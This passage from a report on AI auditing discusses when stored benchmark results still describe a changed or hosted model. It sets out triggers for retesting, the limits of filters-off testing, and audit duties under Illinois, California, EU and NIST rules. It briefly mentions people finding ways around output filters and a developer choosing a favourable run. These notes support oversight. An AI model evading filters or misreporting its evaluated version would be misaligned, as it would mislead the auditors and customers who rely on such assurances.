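| A judge model preferred A's answers to B's | Both sets of responses, each decision, and the judge's version and instructions |
| A knew the score before it released the model | A dated copy of the result and of the decision that cited it |

### When an old result still describes the system

Even if the evidence is complete and the calculation correct, a claim may concern a system that has since changed, and the model's public name does not show whether it has. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a case in which regulators needed to know which version they were dealing with. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, and a group of US state attorneys general demanded corrective action. It remains unclear which version produced the images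 and which version xAI later deployed to fix the problem. Without this information, an auditor could not tell whether a test of the fix covered the version that people were using.

An auditor can meet this problem in three common forms.

**A pre-release test reused for the released system.** A developer often tests a candidate model while still working on it, and may then train it further, compress the weights, write a new system prompt, or add tools and filters before release. The test result still applies to the released system if the weights are identical and someone has shown that the other changes don't affect the result. The developer may also release more than one configuration, for instance during the selective rollouts that Ristea and Mavroudis mention, and a test of one doesn't cover the others.

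A test run with the provider's filters off can support a claim that the product with filters on lacks a capability, but not that it has one. Suppose the model fails every task in a set of cyberattack exercises with the filters off. Filters block or replace outputs, so they are unlikely to make the product better at attacks. The finding therefore also applies to the product, unless the product has tools, time or a harness that the evaluator did not provide. But if the model succeeds on 30 percent of the exercises, the danger of the product depends on how many of the attempts the filters stop, which can only be measured by testing the filters.

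For ordinary ability, the error is in the opposite direction. If A measured its 62% without filters, and the product's filter wrongly refuses three of the tasks that the model passed, the product's pass rate for customers will be 59%.

Old evaluation results do not describe a successor model, because its weights are different. The auditor can still reuse the tasks, tests and images. If the old model was found to have a dangerous ability, the auditor can also assume, as a precaution, that the successor has it until a test shows otherwise. A finding that the old model lacked an ability does not carry over, because the successor may have gained it. Nor does a finding that the old model refused harmful requests, because new training can make refusals more or less likely.

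| Reuse | Changes that should trigger a new test |
|---|---|
| Pre-release test for the released system | Further training or compression of the weights; a new system prompt, tool or source of documents; new default limits or reasoning effort; a separate configuration for some regions or customers |
| Filters off, to show that the product lacks an ability | Further training; new tools or looser limits in the product; a harness that gets more out of the same model |
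| Filters off, to show that the product is safe although the model has the ability | A test of the filters is always necessary, and again after any change to the filters or the model, or when someone finds a way around them |
| Old model's score for its successor | Always |
| Old model's dangerous ability, assumed of its successor | Only if the developer wants to drop the assumption |

A change that triggers retesting does not always require running the whole benchmark. If a new system prompt affects only how the model greets users, a small sample may be enough. Because a provider can make changes without announcing them, an auditor who relies on a list of triggers also needs an expiry date for the stored results and probe prompts to help detect changes.

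### What the law and official guidance require

Illinois has the most detailed audit duty. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois was the third US state to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, after California and New York, and that its law goes further than theirs by requiring an independent audit every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026.

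The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to developers with annual revenues above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. From 2028, such a developer must hire an auditor in which it has no financial interest, and the auditor must report on whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules. Among other things, the rules require the developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results before or when it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one.

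The act therefore requires new disclosures after a substantial modification, but the developer's framework has to describe how the developer decides which modifications are substantial. One developer could count a new system prompt, while another could count only new training. The audit section also has no rule on repeating earlier tests or on when a developer may rely on them again. A separate prohibition on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk might apply to a developer that presented an old result as describing a changed model. That prohibition exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances.

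The access rules affect what a later auditor can reconstruct. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer may forbid copying or removing them and may require the auditor to read them on its premises. The report must describe "the methodology of the audit and the nature of the information reviewed". The developer must keep the full report while the model is deployed and for five years afterward. The audit section sets no such period for the trajectories and verdicts behind the report, so a second auditor could find a complete report whose conclusions nobody can recalculate, as with the README tables in Inspect Evals.

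California's new law comes closer to requiring the evidence itself. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) creates a state registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, after which only registered auditors may conduct audits of the controls and systems that state law requires. Their reports must include any documentation needed to show the basis of the results and must disclose limitations, including "any material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access". Auditors must keep the supporting documentation for at least ten years.

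Under these rules, an auditor who relied on A's 62% would probably have to disclose that A withheld its harness instructions or lost its trajectories. The law does not forbid reliance on earlier results and, like the Illinois audit section, has no test for whether they are still valid. Auditors may not evaluate their own work, including assessments they designed or carried out for the company under audit, so a firm that ran A's benchmark for A could not later audit that run. Licensed accountants who follow their own professional standards are treated as meeting the report and independence requirements, but this exception does not cover the ten-year rule.

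Illinois lets a developer forbid an auditor to take copies, which may leave the auditor without the documents that California requires for audits under its own laws. An auditor who works under both states' rules should settle this in the contract before the work starts.

More rules are probably coming. MLex (2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who expects 2027 to be the year of the AI audit and sees California's legislation as a first step. Ristea and Mavroudis report that the European Union's AI Act requires providers to document a model's architecture and training. For models in high-risk uses or with systemic risk, providers must also assess risks and demonstrate compliance through ongoing audits. Ristea and Mavroudis argue that current AI regulation assumes a reliable way to identify the audited system, which hosted services do not offer.

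Official technical guidance is at an early stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-2, a draft set of practices for automated benchmark evaluations, and took comments until 31 March 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices for validity, transparency and reproducibility as "only beginning to emerge". Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the AI 800-2 practices are voluntary.

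A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover how to interpret results or evaluate agents. It says agents raise further questions about reliability, harness design and sandbox configuration, and refers readers to the NIST draft and other documents for those. Many of its practices also apply to agents, but an auditor could not cite it as a standard for deciding whether A's coding benchmark from March still supports a claim in October.

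### Fresh tests or conditional reuse

With so little guidance, the auditor largely decides whether to run a fresh test or use a stored result. The first argument for a fresh test is that the auditor chooses the day, pins the image and keeps every output, so A cannot select a favourable run. A fresh test also covers the current system, including changes that A has not reported or doesn't know about, whereas conditional reuse protects only against listed changes.

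Stored results have some advantages over fresh tests. Many audit questions concern the past. An Illinois auditor, for example, has to establish whether a developer complied with its duties, such as reporting its risk assessments when it deployed the model, and a test run a year later cannot show that. The old model may no longer be available. A fresh run also has its own hidden dependencies and random variation, so it can wrongly fail a model whose expected score is just above the customer's requirement.

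The last point is weaker than it seems, because chance affected A's stored run too. If the setups match, the auditor can get a better estimate by averaging the two runs than by using either alone. The cost of fresh testing also depends on the claim, because some claims require only rerunning the tests, while others require new attempts by the model.

Whether to use stored results or run a fresh test depends mainly on whether the claim is about the past or the present. An auditor checking a claim about the past needs the stored evidence and should report a gap if A has lost it. For a claim about the present, a fresh test should be the default. Reuse is reasonable if the auditor has positive evidence that nothing on the trigger list has changed and the margin is wide enough that small undetected changes wouldn't alter the conclusion. For a hosted model, that evidence depends on the provider's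 cooperation, so A's contract should require the provider to report every change on the list.

The case for reusing a stored result weakens as the harm from a wrong assurance grows. An auditor might accept A's March score for a customer who wants help with small repairs and needs a score of 55%, but should insist on a new test before confirming that a changed model cannot carry out cyberattacks, even if the old test was flawless.

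Either way, the opinion should be narrow enough for a later reader to check. For A's customer, it could state that the model behind a named service passed 62 of 100 tasks on certain days in March, with four crashes counted as failures and the filters off. It would also say that A has reported none of the changes on the trigger list since then, that the auditor reran the tests on the stored repairs, and that the opinion lapses on a given date or at the next listed change, whichever comes first.
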